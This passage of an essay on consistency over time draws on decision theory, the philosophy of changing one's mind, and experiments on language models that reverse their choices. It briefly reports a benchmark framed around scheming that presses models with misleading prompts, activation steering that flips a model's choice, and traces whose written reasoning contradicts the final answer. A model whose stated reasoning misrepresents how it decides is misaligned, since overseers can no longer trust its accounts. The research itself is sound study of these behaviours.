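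Piccione and Rubinstein add a version in which a program computes the driver's choice anew at each exit. He can then type Y to follow its answer or N to replace it with a program that uses a fixed probability of continuing from then on. Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3. If he would have typed Y at any earlier exit, N has an expected payoff of 1.8 and Y only 1.6, so he has a reason to type N. But if he always types N, he is asked only at the first exit, because the replacement then runs by itself. He can therefore infer that he is at the first exit, where N has an expected payoff of 1.00 and Y a higher one, so he has a reason to type Y.

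In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2023) observe that when the driver sees an exit, he learns that he has not already turned off into the dangerous area. For a driver following the original plan, the odds of ending up somewhere safe rise from 2:1 to 4:1. They calculate that he should continue with a probability of about 0.53, and prove that in their model a driver who updates differently would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Since he has learned something, they do not regard the change from 2/3 as inconsistent. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay had already derived the 0.53 figure but rejected it as a guide to action, because the calculation counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, though the driver gets only one payoff.

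| Probability of continuing | What recommends it | Average payoff if used at every exit |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | The best plan, and stable if the driver controls only the present exit | 1.33 |
| 0.53 | Milano and Perea's update on seeing an exit | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | Stable if the driver also controls later exits | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | The apparent improvement on 2/3 | 1.00 |

Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit gives the driver the best average result over many trips. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the original plan the right rule, though they remain unsure how to resolve the conflict in reasoning. Wei Dai asks why the driver should not work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it, as an updateless agent would. An artificial agent could do this without remembering the earlier exit or estimating which exit it has reached.

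### When evidence gets worse

The driver can't tell where he is because his memory fails. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that when an agent's evidence becomes less informative, the agent should sometimes keep beliefs that only its earlier evidence supported. This conflicts with evidentialism, a common view that beliefs should always match the agent's present evidence.

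In Schwarz's first example, you start building an exact copy of your brain on Monday. By Friday the copy is running in a vat, with the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your evidence consists of those experiences and apparent memories, it no longer favours your being the person over your being the copy, and an evidentialist should be about 50% confident of each. Schwarz thinks you should stay sure that you are the person, because on Monday you knew what would happen by Friday and did not think it would give you any reason for doubt.

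He gives three further arguments against becoming unsure. It would predictably make your beliefs less accurate, because you would also doubt where you were born and whether you went to school. It would cost you money, because on Monday you would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you ever went to school, and on Saturday you would sell it back for $0.60. It would also let you manipulate your beliefs. If you feared that a lump in your neck was cancer, you could have someone make 100 copies of you with harmless lumps, and then become confident that you were one of the copies.

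One might reply that losing information always has such costs. Schwarz answers that nothing forces you to give up the belief, and he describes a case in which you lose no evidence. A coin with a 99% chance of heads decides who gets copied while you and your friend Pedro sleep. On heads, Pedro becomes 99 people and you stay one. On tails, it is the other way round. You wake up and notice that you are not a Pedro. Only one person in 100 would notice this after heads, but 99 would after tails, so the evidence supports heads to degree

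(0.99 × 0.01)/(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

You expected to wake up and not be Pedro, however, so Schwarz says that you should still be 99% confident of heads.

Some philosophers hold that only an agent's present mental state can determine what it should believe, partly because the agent may have no access to its earlier beliefs. Schwarz replies that rules such as Bayesian updating govern how one state of mind develops into the next, without telling the later agent to look up its old beliefs and adopt them. If you see somebody put two apples in an empty box and then take one out, you should think one is left, which requires your first observation to have carried over.

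The purchasing assistant can face the same question if it loses its records. Suppose an audit it reads on Monday makes it 95% confident that supplier A is reliable. A is worth 10 if reliable and nothing otherwise, while B is worth 7 either way, so the assistant values A at 9.5 and prefers it. By Friday the audit is gone, and the remaining file supports only 60% confidence. If the assistant matches its beliefs to the file, it now values A at 6 and switches to B. It has lost evidence for A but learned nothing against it. On Schwarz's view, it should have remained 95% confident.

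The assistant can keep its earlier belief on Friday if it saved its conclusion. Even an evidentialist might accept this, because the assistant usually forms such beliefs on good evidence, so the saved belief is itself evidence that it once had some. If it saved nothing, it has no earlier belief to keep, and the fault lies in the process that should have carried the belief over. Schwarz's argument concerns ideal agents, which never forget. He accepts that an agent with limited memory may do well to discard information it is unlikely to need, so a practical version of his rule would be to save the conclusions that later decisions depend on.

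Unreliable records need different treatment. In another of Schwarz's cases, one of three chests contains a treasure. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday, but if you find the treasure, someone puts you overnight into the state you would be in if the chest had been empty. By Wednesday you remember two empty chests, no matter where the treasure is. Schwarz concludes that you should have a credence of one third that the treasure is in any given chest, as if you had never looked, because your state on Wednesday can't depend on what you saw.

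An artificial agent would be in this position if exactly one of three machines was faulty, the agent inspected two of them, and a clean-up program then changed every "fault" in the agent's log to "no fault". An agent that knew about the program should ignore the log. An agent that did not know about it would always blame the third machine and, if each machine was equally likely to be faulty, would be wrong two times out of three.

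## What language models do when they choose again

A language model that receives the same question in a new conversation normally has no record of its first answer, so it works one out again. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, randomly draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model that reasons before it answers writes a reasoning trace in this way, then draws an answer that depends on the trace. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge at any token, and the difference then feeds into everything the model writes after it.

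### How sampling reverses a choice

Suppose a model chooses A with probability p across all the traces it might write. Two independent runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and 2% when p is 0.99. Users can reduce this disagreement by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs should match. The answer may still be arbitrary, because that single trace can end in a choice that most other traces would not have reached.

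*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) models a language model's choice as posterior sampling. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws one hypothesis with probability equal to its credence in it, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. An agent that maximised expected utility would instead weigh all the hypotheses together.

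The purchasing assistant that lost its audit shows how a maximiser differs from a posterior sampler. The assistant was only 60% confident that supplier A was reliable, so it valued A at 6 and B at 7. A maximiser with those values picks B every time. A posterior sampler assumes that A is reliable in 60% of runs and picks A, then assumes that A is unreliable in the other 40% and picks B. Any two of its runs have a 48% chance of picking different suppliers, and its average result is 6.4.

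Kang's agents play the same game repeatedly and form hypotheses about the other players' strategies. As they see more of the play, their credence concentrates on the strategies that predict it well, so their draws increasingly agree. Kang proves that, under certain assumptions about the game and the agents' initial beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. But the manager who sends the same file again supplies no new evidence, so the assistant's 48% would not fall. Kang's simulations used the model Qwen 3.5-27B to run an agent with posterior sampling built into its procedure. They test what such sampling leads to, and Kang relies on earlier work for the claim that language models naturally choose this way.

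Other theorists leave chance out of their models. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, assume that an AI adviser has one fixed recommendation for each set of options and errs only by misreading the set. If such an adviser made a mistake, it would make the same one whenever it was given the same options.

### Asking again with the first answer hidden

A simple test is to ask a model the same question twice and hide its first answer the second time. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, with questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The second prompt repeated the question, asked for a final answer, and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy.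 The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced with "xx". Most of the results come from Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions.

When the second prompt hid both answers, the model had the same question and no new information, yet it changed its answer in about 12% of cases. Kumaran and colleagues attribute these changes to sampling and to the model's sensitivity to small differences in wording. The 12% figure follows from the paper's averages. With the first answer hidden, the model changed its mind 32.5% of the time across the three kinds of advice, with a rate of 85.0% after disagreement and close to zero after agreement, which leaves about 12% for no advice.

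The model changed its answer more often when it had been less confident at first, as one would expect from sampling. The wording of the prompt probably mattered too. Kumaran and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by 3.3 to make its confidence match its accuracy. Before this adjustment, an answer with an adjusted confidence of 77% had about a 98% chance of being drawn. An exact repeat of the first prompt would change such an answer only about one time in fifty, so most reversals from sampling would occur on questions where the model was nearly undecided.

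When the prompt showed the model its first answer and gave no advice, the model never changed that answer. Its confidence in the answer rose without new evidence, to about 21 percentage points more than Bayes' rule would justify. The visible answer worked like the exception "unless you already prefer B" in Doyle's defaults. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer when it was visible.

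Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and in some runs showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model rejected the wrong answers 74.5% of the time but changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was at least using the question. But the error was obvious in a task this easy, so the result is weak evidence of what the model does with an earlier answer that it can't readily check.

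Advice is new information, so a model that changes its answer after receiving it is not necessarily being inconsistent. In one condition, however, the model was told that the adviser was 50% accurate and that this was chance level, so the advice should have had no effect. When its first answer was hidden, the model still switched to the adviser's answer more than half the time if its initial confidence had been below about 77%. With a 60%-accurate adviser, this threshold rose to 92%. By Bayes' rule, an answer held with 90% confidence is still about 86% likely to be right after such an adviser disagrees, so the model should keep it.

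These questions were factual, so the model was reversing a judgement, not a preference or a plan. The Akrasia Benchmark, which Yang (2025) introduced in *The Seeds of Scheming*, also tests judgements about facts. Akrasia is the Greek term for weakness of will, or acting against one's better judgement. The benchmark has 132 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a model answers one correctly, the tester asks it again in different words, after about 250 tokens of unrelated text, or with a temptation to answer wrongly, such as "Many people say it's London".

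Yang reports detailed results for Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. These models repeated the correct answer 98–100% of the time after the unrelated text and 83–97% of the time under temptation, with Llama the most easily swayed. Among models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, larger ones tended to resist the appeal to popular opinion better, but they were not clearly better at resisting the other temptations.

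The near-perfect repetition after unrelated text is compatible with Gemma's 12%. Yang kept only questions that a model had already answered correctly, and most were easy, so its probability of giving the same answer again was close to one. Kumaran and colleagues made their questions hard enough that the model got about a quarter of them wrong. The label "weakness of will" is open to doubt. A model that changes its answer after being told "many people say" may have treated popular opinion as evidence and given it too much weight, in which case it changed its judgement rather than acting against it.

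### Choosing between sooner and later money

Questions about dated rewards are closer to Strotz's problem, and they have no answer a model could look up. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a numbered list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first choice at which it would take the later payment.

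Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to repeated runs of the same prompt. Any role assigned to the model also stayed the same, so only chance could make the answers differ. Mazyaki and colleagues compare these two models to random number generators. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 27B gave identical answers in every trial.

The models that gave those identical answers also ignored changes that should have mattered, so their consistency is not a sign of good reasoning. Some prompts included an instruction to be future-oriented and others an instruction to be present-oriented, which changes the goals the models are supposed to serve. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both of which reason before answering, adjusted their choices roughly as instructed. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. If an agent derives its choices from its grounds, its answer should stay the same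 when the grounds do and change when a relevant part of them changes, so a tester needs to check both.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, measured how much extra money a model wants for waiting. They offered smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones, and fitted the probability of waiting as

P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b_d · d + b_p · r)

Here d is the delay between the two payments, r is the percentage by which the later one is larger, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An impatient agent has a negative b_d, so it needs a larger r to accept a longer delay. Qwen3-4B instead required less compensation for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as people do, but discounted only weakly over short delays.

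Both models used their thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace before answering. Across several model families, Tak and colleagues found that this mode made choices follow the standard axioms of rational choice more closely, such as preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C. A model that answered at random would often violate these axioms, so better compliance is indirect evidence of steadier preferences. However, the test of delays can't detect the reversals Strotz described, because the formula includes the time between the two payments but not how far in the future both are.

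### Reasoning for one option and choosing the other

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, came across traces that barely differed but ended in opposite choices. They gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B a psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and a larger sum later. For each question, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer changed from "now" to "later". They halved the range at each step until they had located the change to within a dollar. In some runs, they prompted the model to answer as a patient with a heroin addiction.

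In one of those runs, Qwen3-4B chose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the later sum was $924, it wrote "I would prefer $47 today", explained that having the money now would help with its finances and treatment, and answered "now". When the sum was $925, it wrote nearly the same text and answered "later". In another run, it wrote that it would prefer $14 immediately, then chose to wait 19 days for $280.

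The role, the immediate sum and the delay were the same in both of the $47 runs, and the later sum differed by about a tenth of one percent. An agent with a fixed threshold of $925 would also switch there, and the search was designed to find such a point, so the switch alone is not evidence of instability. The case is odd because the reasoning the model wrote before answering "later" supports only taking the money today, so the model did not derive its answer from that reasoning.

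These individual examples can't establish a general rate. But when Qwen3-4B reasoned in this role, it switched to "later" on only three of the 27 questions, and the two contradictory traces may account for two of those switches. It chose the immediate sum on the other 24, even when the later sum was 20 times as large.

If answers near a threshold depend partly on chance, the search will settle on a somewhat arbitrary amount, and the results suggest that this may have happened. They can be compared using k, the daily discount rate in the hyperbolic formula r/(1 + kd). On the ordinary questionnaire, without written reasoning or a special role, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. This makes $100 in 100 days worth $80 to the model and about $43 to a person. The search gave a median k of 0.018 for the same model, which makes the $100 worth about $36. The model therefore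 looks more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient in the search. Individual questions gave values as high as 0.657.

Asking for written reasoning changed the two models' choices in opposite directions. Without written reasoning, and in no special role, Qwen3-4B switched to "later" at some amount on 26 of the 27 questions. With reasoning, it switched on only 10, because it kept repeating that immediate money is useful. It even chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Qwen3-8B switched on 8 questions without reasoning and 12 with it. In the role of the heroin patient, Qwen3-8B once chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, and described this as practice in impulse control.

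### Listing the options in a different order

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on an investment decision, using 960 prompts per model. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, the date by which the decision had to pay off. The researchers ran each prompt twice, once with each option listed first, and counted how often the model made the same choice. The table gives the results for three models. Each figure is based on 48 pairs of prompts.

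| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 year | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With a horizon of two years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the right answer. At this horizon, the small Qwen model always chose the option presented first, so it was wrong half the time. Pooling the results from the two orders would make its choices look random.

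A model that switches investments because the order of a list changed has reversed its choice with no relevant change in the grounds. The money, dates and stated purpose were all the same. One could argue that the grounds had changed, since the order is part of how the prompt describes the options, but it is hardly a reason to prefer one investment to another. People are also sensitive to order, as Weber and colleagues found when they varied which reasons people listed first, but the effect on this model was far larger.

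More capable models did better when a time horizon determined the answer, but some recent models were very unstable when none did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year investment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first, so its choice must have changed in at least 77% of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was equally sensitive to order, at 100% and 23%. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model from the same company, chose the ten-year investment more than 90% of the time in either position.

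These models are among the newest in any of the experiments described here, but their developers have since replaced most of them. The rates in the table vary too much to carry over from one model to another. At a two-year horizon, the share of choices that stayed the same when the order changed ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Twenty chances to give in

In the experiments so far, no agent had to keep to an earlier decision. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or end the run by eating, for a reward of 1. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received 2.

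The paper covers 84,540 runs with eight models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. It reports that 17.6% of agents ate early, although its counts (14,025 of 84,540) give 16.6%.

Ordinary impatience can't explain why an agent would wait for a while and then eat. The reward of 2 gets closer at every step, while the reward of 1 is always immediate. An agent that discounts rewards only by their delay, hyperbolically or otherwise, would therefore either eat at the first step or wait to the end. An agent that draws its choice afresh at each step could eat later, because it has to draw "wait" 20 times in a row to reach the end. If the risk of eating were just under 1% per step, 17.6% of agents would eat before the end. The actual risk was not constant, and GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B tended to eat early.

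Agents may have changed their choices because of new information as well as sampling. The payoffs and rules stayed the same throughout a run, but each prompt gave the current step, and in half of the conditions agents could see what others had recently done. Strack and Taubinsky showed that when people receive new information, even a large shift in their choices can be compatible with consistent preferences. The researchers also assigned personas, telling some agents that they were children or that they craved marshmallows. Personas gave different agents different goals, but each stayed fixed within a run, so a persona can't by itself explain why an agent changed its choice at step 12.

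Persona and elapsed time affected the reasons agents wrote down before eating. Impulse or craving was the main reason in 53.8% of traces from agents playing children, whereas agents playing older people weighed costs and benefits in 63.8% of theirs. Agents that ate in the first six steps cited impulse most often. Those that lasted until the final six steps were more likely to cite costs and benefits or fatigue. A language model does not get tired of waiting, so the agents may have cited fatigue because a person in that situation would be expected to.

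Bogdanov and colleagues also checked whether these traces contradicted themselves by including both a statement in favour of waiting and one in favour of eating. They ranked the traces by how densely they used reasoning words, such as "because", "if" and "but", and divided them into quarters. Contradictions appeared in 0.43%, 1.54%, 1.15% and 1.89% of traces, from the least dense quarter to the densest. The researchers conclude that more reasoning is associated with more inconsistency.

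Density and contradiction are associated, but extremely weakly. Their rank correlation is 0.040, where 1 would be a perfect match, so density accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in ranks. The correlation is statistically significant only because there are nearly 14,000 traces. The share of contradictory traces rises from 0.43% in the lowest quarter of density (about 15 traces) to 1.89% in the highest (about 65).

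Part of the association may come from how the researchers counted. A trace that reads "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" counts as a contradiction because it contains a statement on each side, and the word "but" also raises its density. An agent that writes this may only be admitting that its decision has a downside. The analysis also covers only agents that ate, so it does not show whether agents with contradictory reasoning were more likely to give in. And since each contradiction lies within a single trace, it is not a case of an agent reversing an earlier decision.

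### When a trace settles on an action

A language model can lean towards several options in turn before it finishes reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked this in gpt-oss-20b by interrupting its reasoning at many points and making it choose immediately. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Every prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key, but none of its earlier moves. Within each decision, the prompt therefore stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning varied.

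In the first tenth of a trace, the model gave the move it finally made an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random choice among the four moves. By the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. When the model also stated its choice in the trace, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, usually by hundreds of tokens.

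An agent would be consistent if it always stopped at the same point in the same trace, but with less time to think it could make a different move from the same prompt. The model sometimes switched from a good move to a bad one before making its final choice.

Few of these switches happened because the model corrected a mistake about the grid. At each point in a sample of decisions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model six questions about its current state, such as whether the door was open. The correctness of any of the six answers changed in only 14 of 682 switches. The model may still have done other useful thinking, such as working out a route, which the questions would not have detected. Its reported uncertainty about the grid also fell slightly around the time it settled on a move.

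The text of the trace strongly influenced the choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its likely final move a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The researchers forced a choice immediately after the added sentence, so the model had no chance to correct the error. Even so, the experiment shows how two runs could end differently if they sample different sentences, especially early on, when the model has only a weak preference.

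Another test combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from a different decision. The borrowed reasoning influenced the model's choice more than the grid in the prompt did. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt.

Changing the model's internal activity was much less effective. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces sets of numbers called activations. Okcu and colleagues could read from the activations how firmly the model favoured a move. But when they altered those activations to steer it to a particular move, they succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random alteration. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked 20.8% of the time.

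Rios-Sialer and colleagues had more success with choices about time. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers without writing a separate reasoning trace. They copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and recorded which copies changed the answer. This and other methods identified layers 17 to 35 as important to the choice, especially one part of layer 24. The model's preference formed before it wrote the first word of its answer. Once it had processed the markers between the user's question and its reply, its activations already separated the cases in which it would choose the sooner reward from those in which it would choose the later one.

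The researchers could also shift the preference by adding a fixed pattern to the activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern pushed the model towards the short term. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. The prompt did not change, so a tester could use this method to reverse a choice without changing any of the stated reasons. This does not explain the contradictory answers about $47, because those came from Qwen3-4B when it was writing out its reasoning.

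## Whether reversing on the same grounds is irrational

The small Qwen model was plainly wrong to choose an investment that could not pay out in time. It is harder to say what is wrong with the purchasing assistant, which had good reasons both for recommending supplier A and for switching to B. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who did this would be irrational. Those who think so usually argue that such a person can end up worse off by their own standards.

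### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its main example from John Broome. God has told Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. There are three ways this can end:

- B1+: Abraham refuses to set out, and Isaac lives.
- B1: Abraham sets out but turns back at the foot of the mountain. Isaac lives, but no longer trusts his father.
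- B2: Abraham obeys, and Isaac dies.

B1+ is better than B1. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving a son are such different values that B2 is incommensurable with both B1 and B1+. Abraham can have B1+ by staying at home, but he gives it up for B2, and at the foot of the mountain he gives up B2 for B1. Each choice is permissible because the option he takes is not worse than the one he gives up. Yet he ends up with B1 when he could have had B1+.

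This loss could not happen if B1+ and B2 were equally good. B1 is worse than B1+, so it would also be worse than B2, and Abraham would have no excuse for turning back. Incommensurability allows the loss because two options can remain incommensurable when one of them becomes slightly worse.

The argument also assumes that Abraham may take any option that is not worse than the others still open to him, whatever he turned down earlier. It depends mainly on this assumption. By the time he reaches the mountain, B1+ is no longer available, so it doesn't count against choosing B1. If Abraham also refused to accept anything worse than an option he had already passed up, he could still choose B2 but could not then switch to B1. That stricter rule would need exceptions, since he might learn something on the way that made B1 the best outcome left.

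The assistant is in Abraham's position if cancelling an order with A costs $500. Ordering from B on Monday corresponds to B1+, and ordering from A and then switching to B corresponds to B1. But if cancelling is free, the assistant loses nothing by switching, because it ends up with the same order it could have placed on Monday. The argument from loss therefore counts only against reversals that leave the assistant worse off.

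These costs can add up. The company has already paid any earlier fees whichever supplier it uses next, so each new switch is as permissible as the first. If the assistant reconsiders ten times and switches half the time, it will spend $2,500 on average. This resembles the money pump, an argument against circular preferences that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a dollar for each trade and end up with the computer they started with, three dollars poorer. But a person with circular preferences is driven to make every trade, while the assistant is only permitted to switch between incommensurable options, so it may avoid the loss by luck.

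An agent can also lose in this way without reversing anything. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) describes someone who has no preference between a scuba trip and a safari, even if either one comes with an extra $50. The tickets for the two trips are in separate boxes. The person first decides which box to put $50 in, and later takes one box. They may put the money with the scuba ticket and then take the safari, although they could have had the safari and the $50. They never preferred the scuba trip, so they have not changed their mind.

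### Judging each moment separately

Hedden accepts that agents can lose in these ways but denies that this shows they are irrational. He rejects the following argument. An agent ought not to carry out a sequence of actions when it prefers another available sequence. If it also ought to take each step in the first sequence, it can't do everything it ought to do, so something must be wrong with its preferences.

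He objects that "ought" does not apply to sequences. He argues that an agent's options at any moment are only the decisions it can make at that moment. An option has to be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. A hiker may be able to cross a swollen creek, but if she doubts it, she is not irrational to look for another crossing. A decision meets these conditions, whereas a sequence depends on what a later self will do.

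Hedden compares the stages of one agent's life, which he calls time-slices, to the two prisoners who betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so we don't conclude that the pair is irrational, even though both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

Hedden argues that some of these losses involve an irrational decision and others don't. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views who will inherit $100,000 at sixty and knows that he will be right-wing by then. He can sign away half of the money to left-wing causes now, and at sixty he can give the other half to right-wing causes. Each gift looks best to him when he makes it, but their effects cancel out. If the young man knows he can bind his older self and doesn't, his decision is irrational. If he can't bind his older self,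 or wrongly believes he has done so, he loses the money without making an irrational decision.

The comparison with prisoners fits the nobleman better than Abraham, because the nobleman's two selves want opposite things, while Abraham has the same values at home and at the mountain. Hedden notes that incommensurable options are a special case, because each step is permissible without being preferred.

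Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* takes the same approach to beliefs. It describes a physicist, Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times between breakfast and tea, with no new evidence. At a conference in Frankfurt, different physicists hold a similar range of views, yet they seem reasonable and Frank does not. Hedden attributes the contrast to evidence, which differs among the physicists but stays the same for Frank all day. He does not conclude that people have to agree with their past selves but not with each other. In his view, anybody with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, so Frank was wrong for much of the day, and his changes of mind are only a sign of this.

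He gives two reasons for judging each moment separately. The first comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, vaporises her, and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person, but we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence without settling that question. The second reason is that being rational means believing and acting sensibly from one's own perspective. That perspective consists of one's present mental state, so the past matters only through the traces it has left there.

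The first reason is useful for language models because it is unclear whether separate conversations with the assistant involve one agent or two. On Hedden's view, we can judge Monday's and Friday's answers without deciding this. If the evidence settles the question, at least one of two conflicting beliefs based on that evidence was a mistake. If the file leaves the two suppliers incommensurable, both recommendations may have been fine.

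One reply to Hedden is Schwarz's view that rationality also governs how one state of mind develops into the next. Hedden himself mentions another, which draws on work by Edward Hinchman, Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard. On this second reply, the losses may show that a rational agent must be able to make decisions that settle what it does later. Nothing would then be wrong with Abraham's preferences, and his fault would be that his decision at home did not settle what he did at the mountain.

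### When an earlier decision has authority

In *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Altner (2021) gives the example of Paula, who is based on a student Jean-Paul Sartre described. During the German occupation of France, she must either join the Free French or stay with her elderly mother, and the two options are incommensurable. In the morning she decides to join, but in the evening she feels she is abandoning her mother and decides to stay. The next day she feels she is betraying her political ideals and changes her mind again, and so on until it is too late to do either. Altner calls this "brute shuffling" and thinks it is clearly irrational, although each decision is permissible when she makes it.

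He finds that existing rules do not explain what is wrong:

- Broome's rule is that an intention should last until the agent reconsiders it, or comes to believe that it is fulfilled or impossible to fulfil. This rules out simply forgetting an intention, but Paula reconsiders hers every time.
- Luca Ferrero's rule is to reconsider only if deliberating again would lead to a different decision. This doesn't help Paula, because deliberating again could lead to either decision.
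- David Gauthier's rule is to keep an intention if, given how things have turned out, one's earlier self would have judged it better than the best alternative. Paula can't apply this rule because neither life is better.

She could resolve never to reconsider, but then she would have to leave even if her mother became seriously ill.

Altner's rule builds on Gauthier's. Suppose an agent has decided to do F, still intends to, and then learns S. It should reconsider if and only if S seems to be a reason to reconsider and expecting S would have changed its original conclusion about what it ought to do. The rule doesn't protect decisions the agent made against its own judgement. Once Paula has felt regret about both options, she can take it into account and still decide to join the Free French. When the regret returns, it is no reason to reconsider, because she expected it. A sudden decline in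 her mother's health would be a reason if expecting it would have changed her original conclusion.

This policy is more sensible than shuffling or never reconsidering, but it is less clear whether rationality demands it. Altner admits that he has no direct argument that an intention gets its authority from the deliberation behind it. His case depends on the failure of the other rules and on the judgement that Paula is irrational.

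Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman suggest another way to explain that judgement. They describe someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing will never prevent them from finishing the memo, but they have to stop in time, though they need not have chosen the stopping point in advance. Similarly, Paula's only fault may be that she failed to settle on an option while she still could. On that explanation, there would be nothing wrong with changing her mind once, early on, if she lost nothing by it. Altner's rule would forbid even that unless she had learned something relevant. Paula's case doesn't show which explanation is right, because she goes on until she has lost both options. It seems much less obvious that a single early change of mind, with nothing lost, would be irrational.

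Altner's rule also applies only while the agent still has its earlier intention. If the assistant has no record of Monday's conversation, it has no intention on Friday that it could keep or reconsider. If Monday's recommendation counts as an intention, Broome's simpler rule does apply, because the assistant lost that intention without reconsidering it. Both rules would apply to an assistant that stored its intentions.

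### Who needs stable preferences

Johanna Thoma asks whether an agent that only wants to achieve its ends has any reason to be stable. She begins with a familiar problem in which a viewer starting a coffee break would rather watch one episode of a TV show than none, and none rather than two. After the first episode, the viewer wants a second, but later thinks again that one would have been best. A viewer who foresees this and plans around it watches nothing, despite preferring one episode to none at every point.

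Philosophers have developed this argument for sticking to a plan in two ways. Gauthier argues that a rational agent acts on whichever way of deliberating serves it best overall. Edward McClennen argues that the agent's earlier and later selves should cooperate, since all of them gain. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), Thoma replies that both arguments fail if we judge an agent's choices by its preferences at the time. Given the viewer's preferences after the first episode, the best way of deliberating allows an exception just this once. The argument from cooperation fails because her later self is either a separate agent, which never agreed to anything, or the same agent, who has changed her mind about what she wants.

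One could instead judge choices by the deeper desires behind the agent's preferences. If those desires also shift during the break, the same problem arises. If they favour one episode throughout, she should stop after one because that is what she wants, and the special arguments are unnecessary.

Thoma allows one exception, which is close to the assistant's situation. An agent's desires may permit several rankings throughout. If the viewer moves between these rankings, she may end up watching nothing, which is worse according to all of them. Sticking to one ranking prevents this. Thoma thinks this exception covers only some real temptations.

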